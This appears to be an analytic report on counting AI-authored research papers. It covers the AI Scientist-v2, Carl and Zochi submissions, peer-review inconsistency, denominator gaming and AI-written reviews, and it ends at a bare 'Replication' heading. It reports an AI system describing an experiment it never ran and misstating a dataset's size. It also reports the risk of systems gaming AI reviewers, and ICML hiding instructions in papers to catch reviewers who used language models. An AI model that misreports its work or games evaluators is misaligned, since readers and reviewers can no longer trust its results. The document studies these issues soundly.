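1. A model receives a topic and proposes a hypothesis with experiments to test it. It searches a database of published papers for similar work and revises the proposal.
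2. The system writes several versions of the experiment's code and runs them side by side. It tries to repair the versions that crash and improve the ones that work, and a language model picks the best.
3. It repeats this search in four stages, which cover a basic prototype, the tuning of settings, the main experiments and ablation studies. An ablation study changes or removes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes.
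4. A model that can read images checks the graphs. If it finds a missing legend or a misleading plot, the system treats that version as faulty.
5. A reasoning model writes the whole paper in one pass, then revises it to fit the page limit and to match the captions to the figures.

A run can try up to 57 versions of the code and takes from several hours to 15 hours. For the workshop papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o judged the results. Both models date from 2024, so the weaknesses of these papers are poor evidence of what systems can do in late 2026.

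### Three papers at an ICLR workshop

The team sent three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at ICLR 2025 that welcomes negative results. ICLR's leaders and the workshop's organisers agreed to the experiment, and a university ethics board approved it. The workshop received 43 submissions in all. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and could decline to review papers that might be.

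One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and put it in about the top 45 per cent of submissions. The team withdrew it, as everyone had agreed beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled whether AI-generated papers belong in ordinary venues.

The withdrawal makes it debatable whether the workshop accepted the paper. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) explains that the organisers skipped the meta-review, where they weigh the reviews and make a decision, and could in theory have rejected the paper at that stage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Lu et al., 2026) reports that the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it. The paper would be included in a count of papers that scored above the threshold, but not in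 a count of published papers.

Reviewers rejected the other two. One examined how label noise (wrong labels in training data) affects a model's confidence in its answers. Two of its reviewers gave it a 3, and one of them wrote that the paper "is not finished". It claimed to have tested standard remedies and found that they helped little, but it reported no results for them. The team checked the code and found that the system had written one of the remedies but never run it. The system had seen both the plan and the code while writing, so it probably described the experiment as if it had taken place.

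The other rejected paper was about detecting crop pests in photographs. It listed the dataset size as 25,126 images, but the system had used about 2,500 because the team had cut the dataset to a tenth of its size to save time.

The team also reviewed all three papers and judged none of them good enough for ICLR's main track. They gave their best paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop paper and 4 as a conference paper, and the label-noise paper 3 and 2.

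### The negative result and its errors

The highest-scoring paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The system trained small neural networks to work out arithmetic expressions. It added a penalty for large changes in the networks' internal representations from one symbol to the next, which was meant to help them learn the structure of the expressions. The penalty did not significantly improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

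The team found several errors when they checked the paper against its code:

- The text implied that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, but the code applied it to the embeddings, an earlier layer that represents the input symbols.
- The paper described two types of network as performing about equally well, although one had scored 100 per cent and the other 85.
- A caption misread the graph above it.
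- The paper credited a well-known type of network, the LSTM, to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 article that introduced it.
- Some of the settings listed in the appendix were not the ones in the code.

The most serious problem was overlap between the training and test data. The team regenerated the data ten times and found that about 57 per cent of the test set also appeared in the training set. The real overlap was probably much larger. The code joins two numbers from 1 to 9 with an operator, so the two operators in the team's check allow only 162 different expressions (9 × 9 × 2). The chance that 1,000 random training examples all miss a given expression is about one in 500 ((161/162)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002), so nearly every test question should have been in the training set. Counting repeated test expressions only once while still dividing by all 200 test examples would give a figure of 57 per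 cent.

If this is right, the experiment mostly tested memory, and its negative result is weak evidence about whether the penalty would help with unfamiliar expressions. The team said the overlap could undermine the results but still called the paper technically sound.

Two of the three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. Neither review mentions the overlap, which is much easier to see in the code than in the paper. The reviewer who gave a 7 liked the idea of constraining the hidden states, but the code did not constrain them. The other reviewer gave a 6 with a confidence of 2 out of 5, which on the workshop's form means the reviewer quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

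### What the *Nature* article added

Lu and colleagues' article appeared in *Nature* in March 2026 and reports no further submissions to human reviewers. Its main addition is the Automated Reviewer, which produces five AI reviews of a paper and then has a model combine them into a decision, as a senior reviewer would.

The Automated Reviewer had a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent on ICLR papers from 2025, which could not have been in the underlying model's training data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. Human reviewers also scored 66 per cent in a 2021 NeurIPS experiment in which two committees judged the same papers independently.

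The human committees and the Automated Reviewer had equal scores but made different kinds of error. The committees accepted 17 per cent of the papers that should have been rejected by the experiment's standard, while the Automated Reviewer accepted 52 per cent of the papers that ICLR had rejected. ICLR had accepted about 44 per cent of the papers in the 2025 sample. Out of 100 papers with the same mix, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 66, including 29 that ICLR would have rejected.

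Lu and colleagues used this reviewer to grade papers that the AI Scientist wrote with different language models. Papers from newer models scored higher, and those from the newest models came close to the borderline for a workshop. Because the reviewer is lenient, the upward trend is more informative than the scores. Even the trend could mislead if newer models are simply better at writing what an AI reviewer rates highly.

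The article lists newer models for the system than the 2025 report does, including Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released after the workshop finished its reviews. The earlier report is therefore the better starting point for reproducing the workshop papers.

In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the project's senior researchers, estimated that a paper costs about $140. That covers one run, but the team ran the system several times for each of its three submissions, so the total cost of getting one paper above the threshold was higher, even without counting the team's time. Clune described the papers as "okay but not great".

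### Carl's workshop papers

Autoscience, an American start-up, announced its system Carl at almost the same time. Carl reads published papers, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs the code, and drafts the paper. According to TechForge (2025), people still told Carl to continue or stop at certain points to avoid wasting computing time, and they corrected the citations and formatting. They also copied text in and out of some OpenAI models that Carl could not access. Only the first paper needed their help with the related-work section and the language.

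Autoscience sent four papers to ICLR 2025 workshops, which accepted three. The company says its staff checked every line of code and reran the experiments before submitting, and that researchers from several universities verified the work at a hackathon. It later withdrew the accepted papers to avoid controversy while conferences worked out their rules.

Sakana AI and Autoscience disagree about who came first. In a footnote to its announcement, Sakana AI wrote that papers from a rival whose details match Carl's went to the Tiny Papers track, which has lower requirements than most workshops, and that the reviewers had on average recommended rejection. Autoscience replied that Carl had a higher success rate and had passed a meta-review, and that its papers went to standard workshops instead of one devoted to negative results. However, TechForge also places the papers in the Tiny Papers track,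 which weakens Autoscience's claim that the workshops were standard.

Carl's higher success rate (three out of four against one out of three) is very little evidence that it is the better system. If the two systems were equally good, Carl would still lead by at least this much about 37 per cent of the time. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, also said that the company sometimes produced more papers than its staff could read, so the four submissions were probably selected from a larger number, as Sakana AI's were.

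A later paper by Carl is more relevant to a count of safety research. Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, reports that an ICLR 2025 workshop accepted "Investigating Alignment Signals in Initial Token Representations" as a full-length paper. Carl trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to predict from the first few tokens whether the model would refuse a request. The probe was right 93.1 per cent of the time. How good that accuracy is depends on the share of requests the model refused. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 50 per cent of the time if the model refused half of the requests, and 90 per cent if it refused nine in ten.

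Autoscience says people changed only the citations and formatting of this paper. If so, it meets the threshold that AI do most of the work at every stage. It is about how models refuse requests, so it counts as safety research under ETO's broad definition and probably under Silva's narrower one.

### Zochi's paper at ACL 2025

In 2025, ACL, the leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by the company Intology's system Zochi for its main proceedings. The paper is about jailbreaks, a topic that counts as safety research under all three definitions compared earlier. It is arguably the first AI-authored safety paper at a major venue, if AI authorship means that AI did most of the work at every stage.

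Intology says that people gave Zochi only a general area, new jailbreaking methods. Zochi read the literature, chose a direction within that area, designed the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Intology submitted only this paper. It reports a meta-review score of 4, which it says put the paper in the top 8.2 per cent of submissions.

Intology also says that people made the figures, formatted the citations, corrected small writing errors, and checked all of the results and code before submission. By its account, people also wrote the replies to the reviewers without using Zochi. Replies can affect whether a paper is accepted, because authors use them to clear up misunderstandings and defend their choices. The Agents4Science form would not record this work, since its four stages end with writing the manuscript.

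The ACL paper's history raises another doubt about how independently Zochi worked. Intology had already published a preliminary version at an ICLR workshop, using an earlier version of the system. *The AI Scientist-v2* lists Intology's early work among projects that relied on some human oversight. If people made research decisions for the workshop version, some of them probably carried over into the ACL paper, even if the later system worked alone.

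The workshop version of *TEMPEST* lists two people, Zhou and Arel, in its byline and no AI system. Intology says that authorship of Zochi's work remains with human researchers, and it recommends naming AI systems in the acknowledgements. The ACL version presumably follows the same policy. A byline count would therefore miss the paper that forecasters would most want to include. They know about it because Intology, which had a product to promote, announced the result.

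Carl's refusal paper and Zochi's jailbreak paper are both on subjects where a program can measure success, by checking whether a probe predicted a refusal correctly or whether a jailbreak attempt worked. This lets a system try many variations and keep the best without waiting for a person's judgement. The two papers are evidence that AI can automate measurable safety work, but they provide little evidence about the conceptual work that worries Carlsmith, for which nobody has such a test.

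### Later systems

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tokyo gave their system a narrower task. They compare the system to a student whose supervisor assigns a paper to improve on. People choose the paper, get its authors' permission and prepare its code. The system looks for a weakness in the method, proposes a fix, and revises the code until the results beat the original. It then runs ablation studies and writes a new paper.

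Three published papers served as starting points. Two were about out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising kinds of input that were absent from a model's training data. The third was about identifying which texts a language model was trained on. New papers on out-of-distribution detection could count as safety research under ETO's definition, but would probably fall under reliability in Silva's.

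The AI reviewer DeepReviewer gave the system's papers an average score of 5.75, compared with 3.25 for the next-best recent system, AI Researcher, and 2.75 for the AI Scientist-v2. The first version of the AI Scientist scored 3.30, higher than v2, although only v2 has had a paper pass human review. DeepReviewer's ranking may therefore not reliably predict what human reviewers would accept.

Miyai and colleagues also submitted papers to Agents4Science. In their summary of the results, they describe important limitations that the reviews and their own checks revealed, and mention no acceptance. They warn in their risk report that a system can learn to raise its review score without improving the research. They also describe trouble with citations, interpreting results and spotting fabricated descriptions.

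Continuing until the results improve also risks a false success, because the system may make up to 50 attempts at this stage. If a useless change beats the original by luck one time in 20, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The ablation studies may expose some of these, but a reader who sees only the final paper can't tell how many attempts came before it.

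A single system, FARS, wrote 143 of the AI-generated papers in Oh and colleagues' benchmark. Those papers belong in a count of everything posted online, but a count of acceptances can include only papers that a venue has reviewed.

Sakana AI's next system has more human involvement than the AI Scientist-v2 did, at least in the work that reached reviewers. In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe using it for a paper accepted as a main-conference talk at ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

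People chose the subject, an old method of training neural networks called error diffusion, and wrote rules that a valid experiment had to follow. One rule prohibited the system from secretly using backpropagation, the standard method that error diffusion is supposed to replace. Within these rules, the system invented a way to extend error diffusion from two categories to many, ran the experiments and drafted the paper. People then moved the work to a new set of tasks, checked every reference and corrected overstated claims. For example, they changed a claim that the new method "significantly exceeds" the standard one on some tasks to a claim that the two performed on par.

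Lange and colleagues counted the words that changed at each step, which no other developer discussed here has done:

| Step | Words added | Words deleted | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's draft | – | – | about 3,790 |
| Submitted version | 664 | 405 | about 4,050 |
| Final version | 1,329 | 630 | about 4,750 |

If people wrote all of the additions, these figures imply that the system wrote between about 58 and 71 per cent of the final text. The lower figure assumes that the deletions in the final revision removed only the system's words, and the higher figure assumes that they removed only words people had added earlier. The paper would therefore count as AI-written at a threshold of half the text, but not at 95 per cent. It is not about safety, and "AI-assisted" is the better label because Lange and colleagues describe it as the work of human researchers who used the system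 as a tool.

The system also worked alone. In one set of tests, it ran 70 projects on five subjects, using different language models and coding tools, and finished a manuscript for each. Only an AI reviewer graded these manuscripts. One of the five subjects was sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to find out what a model's internal activity represents. Fourteen of the manuscripts were therefore on a subject that many people would count as safety research, but none of them would appear in a count of peer-reviewed papers.

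### Announced acceptances are a minimum

A list of accepted papers compiled from announcements like these will leave out papers that nobody announced. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers. This is stricter than ICLR's written policy for that year, which required disclosure and a responsible human author. Researchers who heard Sui's version of the rule would have good reason to say little about a paper that AI had mostly written. Sui also said that journals and conferences usually have no reliable way to detect such papers.

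Some developers make their systems' papers easy to identify. Sakana AI watermarks everything its AI Scientist writes and recommends that others do the same. This helps observers identify papers only from developers who are willing to disclose them.

Even for announced papers, outsiders can confirm some claims much more easily than others. Luo and colleagues list both versions of the AI Scientist as open-source, and Carl and Zochi as closed. The next table compares each developer's claims with what others have been able to check.

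| System | Developers' claims | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | No person edited the three papers; one would probably have been accepted | The workshop's reviewers scored the papers without knowing which were AI-generated. The papers, the code and some of the reviews are public. |
| Carl | Three of four workshop papers accepted; people changed only citations and formatting in the later paper on refusals | Autoscience published reviews of two early papers, and Sakana AI points out that they leaned towards rejection. Outsiders can't run the system. |
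| Zochi | People gave only a general area, made the figures and fixed small errors; meta-review score of 4 | ACL's reviewers judged the finished paper. They could not see how much of the research Zochi had done, and outsiders can't run the system. |
| Jr. AI Scientist | Higher scores from an AI reviewer than earlier systems | Agents4Science reviewed submissions and found weaknesses. The papers that the system started from are public. |
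| FARS | Turns a research idea into a finished paper | Oh and colleagues examined 143 of its papers for broken connections between their parts. |
| The Agentic Scientist | One human-supervised paper accepted; word counts for the human edits | ALIFE's reviewers judged the submitted version. The system's code is public. |

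## What an acceptance says about a paper

The best outside evidence for the AI Scientist-v2, Carl and Zochi is that human reviewers scored or accepted their papers. Reviewers accept good papers more often than bad ones, but they also reject many good papers and accept some bad ones, and different reviewers can reach different decisions on the same paper.

### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how often two committees reach different decisions on the same paper. In 2014 its programme chairs had about a tenth of the submissions reviewed by two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers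 at the 2021 conference, without telling the committees.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (includes 118 withdrawals in 2021) | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

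The 23 per cent disagreement rate understates how much the two committees differed over which papers to accept, because most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. A paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other, compared with a 14.9 per cent chance for a paper that one committee rejected.

Some of these papers were close calls. The 2021 figure falls to 16 per cent if we ignore disagreements where a committee had marked its decision as open to change. But on 24 papers, the two committees unanimously reached opposite decisions.

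Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment since. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) instead estimated from public review scores that two committees would have disagreed on 20 to 25 per cent of ICLR papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. These estimates may be slightly low, because the same method gave 21.9 per cent for NeurIPS 2021, where the true figure was 26.6 per cent excluding withdrawn papers.

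Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion. After they corrected for reviewers who were generally harsh or lenient, about half of the variation in scores came from quality that reviewers agreed on, and half from individual reviewers' opinions. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between scores and citations seven years later, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores were associated with more citations. They concluded that the 2014 reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. An acceptance is therefore better evidence that an AI-authored paper avoids obvious faults than that it is important.

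Counting only the most prestigious acceptances would make the count noisier. In 2021, one of the two committees picked 29 papers for talks or "spotlight" status and the other picked 25, with three papers in common.

### How far to update on one acceptance

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) fitted a simulation of peer review to both NeurIPS experiments. In the simulation, a paper in the top 0.5 per cent of submissions by quality has a 98 per cent chance of acceptance. The chance is 74 per cent for papers between the top 3 and 10 per cent, 51 per cent for those between the top 10 and 25 per cent, and 5 per cent for those in the bottom half. Quality here means what reviewers would agree on if enough of them read the paper, so a judgement that they all get wrong still counts as correct.

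Overall, the simulated conference accepts 63 per cent of the papers in the top quarter. It accepts a quarter of all submissions, so it must also accept about 12 per cent of the rest. Bayes' rule turns these figures into a change of belief:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if the papers are strong ÷ chance if they are weak)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI system writes papers in the top quarter for quality, and otherwise expects all its papers to fall below that.

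| What the reader learns | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system submitted one paper, and it got in | 63% | 12% | 36% |
| It submitted ten, and at least one got in | over 99.9% | 73% | 13% |
| It submitted ten, and exactly one got in | 0.1% | 38% | under 0.1% |

If a system's only submission is accepted, that is considerable evidence that it can reliably write acceptable papers, though not enough to be confident. One acceptance from ten submissions is strong evidence that it can't. A developer who announces the acceptance without disclosing the nine rejections can make it look as though the system submitted one paper and succeeded.

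### Why a count needs the number of submissions

If each of n papers has a chance p of acceptance, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The value of p varies a lot between venues. Intology says workshops accept roughly 60 to 70 per cent of submissions. ACL accepted about 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions to its main track in 2025, or about 20 per cent. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 that year, or about 24.5 per cent, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICML accepted 26.6 per cent in 2026.

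| Papers submitted | Chance for each | Chance of at least one acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 3, to a workshop | 65% | 96% |
| 3, to a selective main track | 20% | 49% |
| 100 weak papers, to a selective main track | 5% | 99% |

A workshop would accept about two of three typical papers, so the AI Scientist-v2's one acceptance from three submissions is unremarkable. Zochi's ACL paper is more impressive, provided Intology submitted nothing else. Papers by the same system tend to share faults, so the true chance of at least one acceptance is somewhat lower than the formula gives.

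Authors can also submit a paper to several conferences in turn. A paper with a 5 per cent chance at each of five conferences has a 23 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

A venue's acceptance rate doesn't measure how good its papers are. Agents4Science accepted 19 per cent of its complete submissions, close to ACL's rate, but it was choosing among AI-led papers. The rate also depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions but accepted or rejected only 13,763, largely because authors withdrew thousands of others. An acceptance rate of 28 per cent of all valid submissions would be 40 per cent of decided ones.

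Some venues make it easier than others to find out how many papers a developer submitted. In 2021, NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors agreed to release them. ICLR expects authors to be willing to be publicly linked to a paper whether or not it is accepted, so an observer who knows which authors work with a system can also look for its rejected papers. ICLR has also capped submissions at 20 per author for 2027, but 20 weak papers are enough to make one lucky acceptance likely.

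### Denominator gaming

Mass submission could also change the results of everyone else's papers. Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, describe an attacker who floods a conference with weak AI-generated papers and doesn't want them accepted. If the conference keeps accepting the same share of submissions, the flood forces it to accept more papers in total. The extra places go to other people's work, including a few genuine papers that the attacker cares about. If every AI paper fails,

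human acceptance rate = α × (1 + AI papers ÷ human papers)

where α is the share of all submissions that the conference accepts. With 20,000 human papers, 5,000 AI papers and an α of 25 per cent, the conference accepts 6,250 papers, and the human acceptance rate rises from 25 to 31 per cent.

Shan and colleagues' main evidence is that acceptance rates have barely changed while submissions have risen sharply. From 2021 to 2025, NeurIPS's main-track rate averaged 25.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and ACL's averaged 21.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.6. But by their own figures, rates varied much more at other conferences, with standard deviations of 2.8 points at ICML and 3.2 at AAAI.

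A steady acceptance rate doesn't prove that chairs follow a quota, because a fixed standard would also produce one if new submissions were about as good as the old ones. The NeurIPS 2025 chairs say that they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold and that space played a negligible role. Nobody knows whether chairs would lower their standard if thousands of bad papers arrived, because past rates come mostly from years when that didn't happen.

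The assumption that nearly all AI papers fail is also too strong. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, even papers in the bottom half have a 5 per cent chance of acceptance, so about 250 of the 5,000 AI papers would get in. These acceptances are a bigger problem for forecasters than the gaming itself, because if AI submissions doubled to 10,000 the next year, about 500 would be accepted even if the papers were no better. A conference that lowered its standards to keep its acceptance rate steady would accept even more.

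Submitting fake papers to raise the acceptance rate of genuine ones looks like poor value as a deliberate attack. NeurIPS received 30,709 submissions in 2026. Raising the acceptance rate for those papers from 25 to 30 per cent would take about 6,100 fake ones. At $15 each, an early estimate that Shan and colleagues cite for the first AI Scientist, they would cost about $92,000. An attacker with ten genuine papers would gain half an acceptance on average, and every other author would get the same benefit for free. The more likely danger is that thousands of people submit weak AI papers, sincerely hoping to get them accepted, which has the same effect on the totals.

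Shan and colleagues suggest that conferences announce in advance a range for how many papers they will accept, regardless of how many are submitted. That would remove the incentive for gaming, but any weak AI papers that got through would take places from better papers.

### What reviewers miss

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, checked the references in 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. That is only about 1 per cent of the papers, but at least three reviewers had read each one, and a reference that doesn't exist is among the easiest errors to check for.

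The NeurIPS board responded that invented citations do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a blog post, objects that this makes some fictional evidence tolerable if it was an honest mistake. The post also describes a researcher who gave a language model a correct reference list and asked it only to fix the formatting, but the model added a paper that did not exist. An invented citation is therefore a sign of careless checking and only weak evidence that AI did the research.

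Errors in the science are harder to see. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which researchers deliberately inserted a flaw into a paper. Only one of 79 human reviews identified it. In the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, the chairs rejected four papers for a "fatal flaw" after one of the two committees had accepted them. With a single committee, those papers might have reached the conference.

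### Reviews written with AI

There are too few reviewers for the number of papers submitted. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports 17,087 submissions to the shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences, 62 per cent more than in January, while the number of qualified reviewers rose by only 23 per cent. Many reviewers now use AI to help them review.

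Pangram's developers examined 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 21 per cent as entirely AI-generated, according to *Скандал в света на ИИ*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random and each paper had four reviews, about 61 per cent of papers would have received at least one AI-generated review, and only about 3 per cent would have received three or more. On these figures, AI reviews often influenced a decision but rarely outnumbered the human reviews.

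In 2026 ICML tried to enforce a ban on using AI to review papers. It hid instructions in the papers so that a language model given the file would put two particular phrases into its review. Kim and colleagues report that the organisers caught 398 reviewers this way and rejected 497 papers on which those reviewers were authors. The "AI use" in Semafor's headline, *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, was therefore in reviewing other people's work. The rejections are not evidence of whether AI wrote the rejected papers, and shouldn't enter a count of AI-authored ones.

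The ban applied to only some of ICML's reviewers. The others could use AI to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In a later survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent of those under the looser policy admitted at least one forbidden use. The true figures could be higher, because people who break rules may be less willing to answer the survey and the organisers excluded those they had caught.

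Kim and colleagues tested the policies' effect. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, they randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the looser policy. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent of those under the looser policy, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews were about 7 per cent longer under the looser policy.

This is reassuring about the policies, but it doesn't show what happens when AI does the reviewing. Pangram classified 59 per cent of sampled reviews as human-written among the papers moved to the ban, against 37 per cent under the looser policy, so the experiment changed about one review in five. The acceptance rates have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so if the effect grows in proportion to AI use, replacing every human review with an AI one could still change the acceptance rate by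 around 10 points. Kim and colleagues did not compare how AI-authored and human-authored papers fared, the comparison that matters most for this count. NeurIPS designed a more direct test for 2026, randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with a chatbot, or with a chatbot and structured guidance.

### When AI judges AI

*APRES* (2026) found that pairs of AI review committees agreed on their decisions more often than the human committees at NeurIPS had. However, Cortes and Lawrence warn that consistent decisions are not necessarily correct. For example, two committees that both chose papers by the length of the reference list would choose badly even though they agreed almost perfectly.

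Human reviewers have different blind spots, so a second or third reviewer can catch a flaw the first missed. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. If all three rely on the same model, and it makes the same mistake each time, all three miss it 50 per cent of the time.

The problem gets worse if the author also uses that model. An AI system can revise its paper until the model rates it highly, and the reviewers' copy will then probably rate it highly too. The acceptance would show that the model rates the paper highly, which the system's developer could have found out without submitting it. This is one reason to treat acceptances at Agents4Science differently from those at an ordinary conference, since AI reviewers there decided which papers human experts would read.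 For other venues, an observer should record what AI use each conference allowed its reviewers, because a rising acceptance rate for AI-authored papers could come from a change in the reviewing.

### The case for counting acceptances anyway

A review process that the best papers pass 98 per cent of the time and bottom-half papers pass 5 per cent of the time is informative, even if it sorts the papers in between badly. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, an essay about the ICML rejections, therefore goes too far in calling the conference's trust-based system of review "already meaningless".

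Acceptance also has advantages that few other measures share. Someone other than the developer makes the decision, and the conference publishes it on a known date, so two forecasters can agree on whether it happened. Acceptances at a selective venue are also hard to fake in bulk. If each weak paper had a 5 per cent chance, ten acceptances would take about 200 submissions. Under ICLR's new cap, those would need at least ten authors willing to sign them. ICLR also limits each author to one paper with no qualified reviewer among its authors. At a workshop that accepts 65 per cent of submissions, about 15 papers would be enough for ten acceptances.

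Luck matters much less in a large count than in a single announcement. If observers knew that AI systems had submitted 1,000 papers to a main track and that 150 had been accepted, they could estimate the acceptance rate at 15 per cent, give or take about 2 points. They could then compare it with the conference's overall rate of about 25 per cent and check each year whether the gap was closing.

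## Weighting papers by quality

A plain count of accepted papers gives a minor variation on a known jailbreak the same value as a method that every laboratory goes on to use. The quality weight w, the last term in the formula, lets better papers add more to the total. An observer could base this weight on citations, attempts to replicate the results, or experts' grades.

### More papers, but how good?

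Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues looked for signs of AI writing in the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024 (*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, *Science*, 2025). They compared researchers before and after their first abstract with such signs. On arXiv, apparent AI users went on to post 36.2 per cent more papers than similar researchers who showed no signs of AI use. The increase was 52.9 per cent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and 59.8 per cent on SSRN, which mostly covers the social sciences.

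These figures are only a rough guide to safety research, because the comparison left out the core AI subfields. They also don't prove that AI caused the increase. Someone about to write a lot of papers may be more likely to start using AI, and also has more chances to set off the detector.

The study tested whether complex prose is still a sign of good research. Among preprints without signs of AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed venue, but among AI-assisted preprints they were less likely to. Review scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. The study did not find that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

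Other evidence on quality is more reassuring. ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output. We Should Embrace It* (2026) describes a study of social and behavioural scientists in which AI users published substantially more papers with no decline in quality. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that many established trends in scientific language, ideas and collaboration continued unchanged after 2022.

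A weighted total is the number of papers multiplied by their average weight. If the number of papers rises by 36.2 per cent and their average weight falls by about 27 per cent, the total stays the same (1 ÷ 1.362 ≈ 0.73). Someone who knows only the number of papers can't tell whether this has happened.

Mathematics is a more extreme case. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. A successful check is very strong evidence that the theorem is true as stated in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the manuscript's claim and judge whether the theorem is new or important. Without a machine-checked proof, correctness is also in doubt. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers an earlier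 set of research-level problems, acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

OpenAI's previous release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, contained ten results, but each resolved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. The October release contains 72 times as many results, but that count doesn't show which release contributed more to mathematics. Willison (2026), who writes a blog on software and AI, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each of the ten results at under $2,000 but gave no figure for problems the model failed to solve. If it failed on nine problems for every one it solved, each success cost up to $20,000.

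### Citations

Citations are easy to collect, and the people who cite a paper usually know the field. But citations arrive slowly, because other researchers must first read a paper, build on it and publish their own. Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years before they compared citations with review scores. If a forecaster counted citations at the end of the year of publication, papers from January would have had almost a year to collect them, and papers from December almost no time. Comparing each paper only with others from the same month corrects for this, but the counts would still be too small to be informative.

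A few papers receive most of the citations, so one heavily cited paper can outweigh dozens of others. Weighting each paper by the logarithm of one plus its citations reduces this effect. A paper with 120 citations then counts twice as much as one with 10, instead of 12 times as much.

Novelty can raise or lower a paper's citation count regardless of its quality. An unfamiliar idea may take years to be recognized, while the first paper of its kind attracts attention for being first. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Zochi's jailbreak paper as an example of automated research, not for its findings about jailbreaks. The preprint that introduced the first AI Scientist had more than 100 citations by early February 2025. That same month, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) found serious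 faults in what the system produced.

AI-written papers can also cite one another. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote about 1,500 mini-papers with at least five references each. Posting them all would have added at least 7,500 citations to the literature without any person judging the cited work useful. Beel and colleagues paid about $6 in model fees per manuscript, so someone could buy a paper 50 citations for about $300 by generating 50 manuscripts that cite it.

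AI also changes which papers receive citations. In their *Science* study, Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted AI cited work that was on average about four and a half months newer and slightly less cited. The first AI Scientist, by contrast, mostly cited old work, and only five of its 34 references dated from 2020 or later. It also wrote a paper on "e-fold cross-validation" without citing the existing papers that used that exact name. Weighting papers by citations would therefore give different results if AI systems, rather than people using AI, wrote most of the citing papers. The *Science* study covers only part of the change, because it examined only references that the researchers could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

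### Replication

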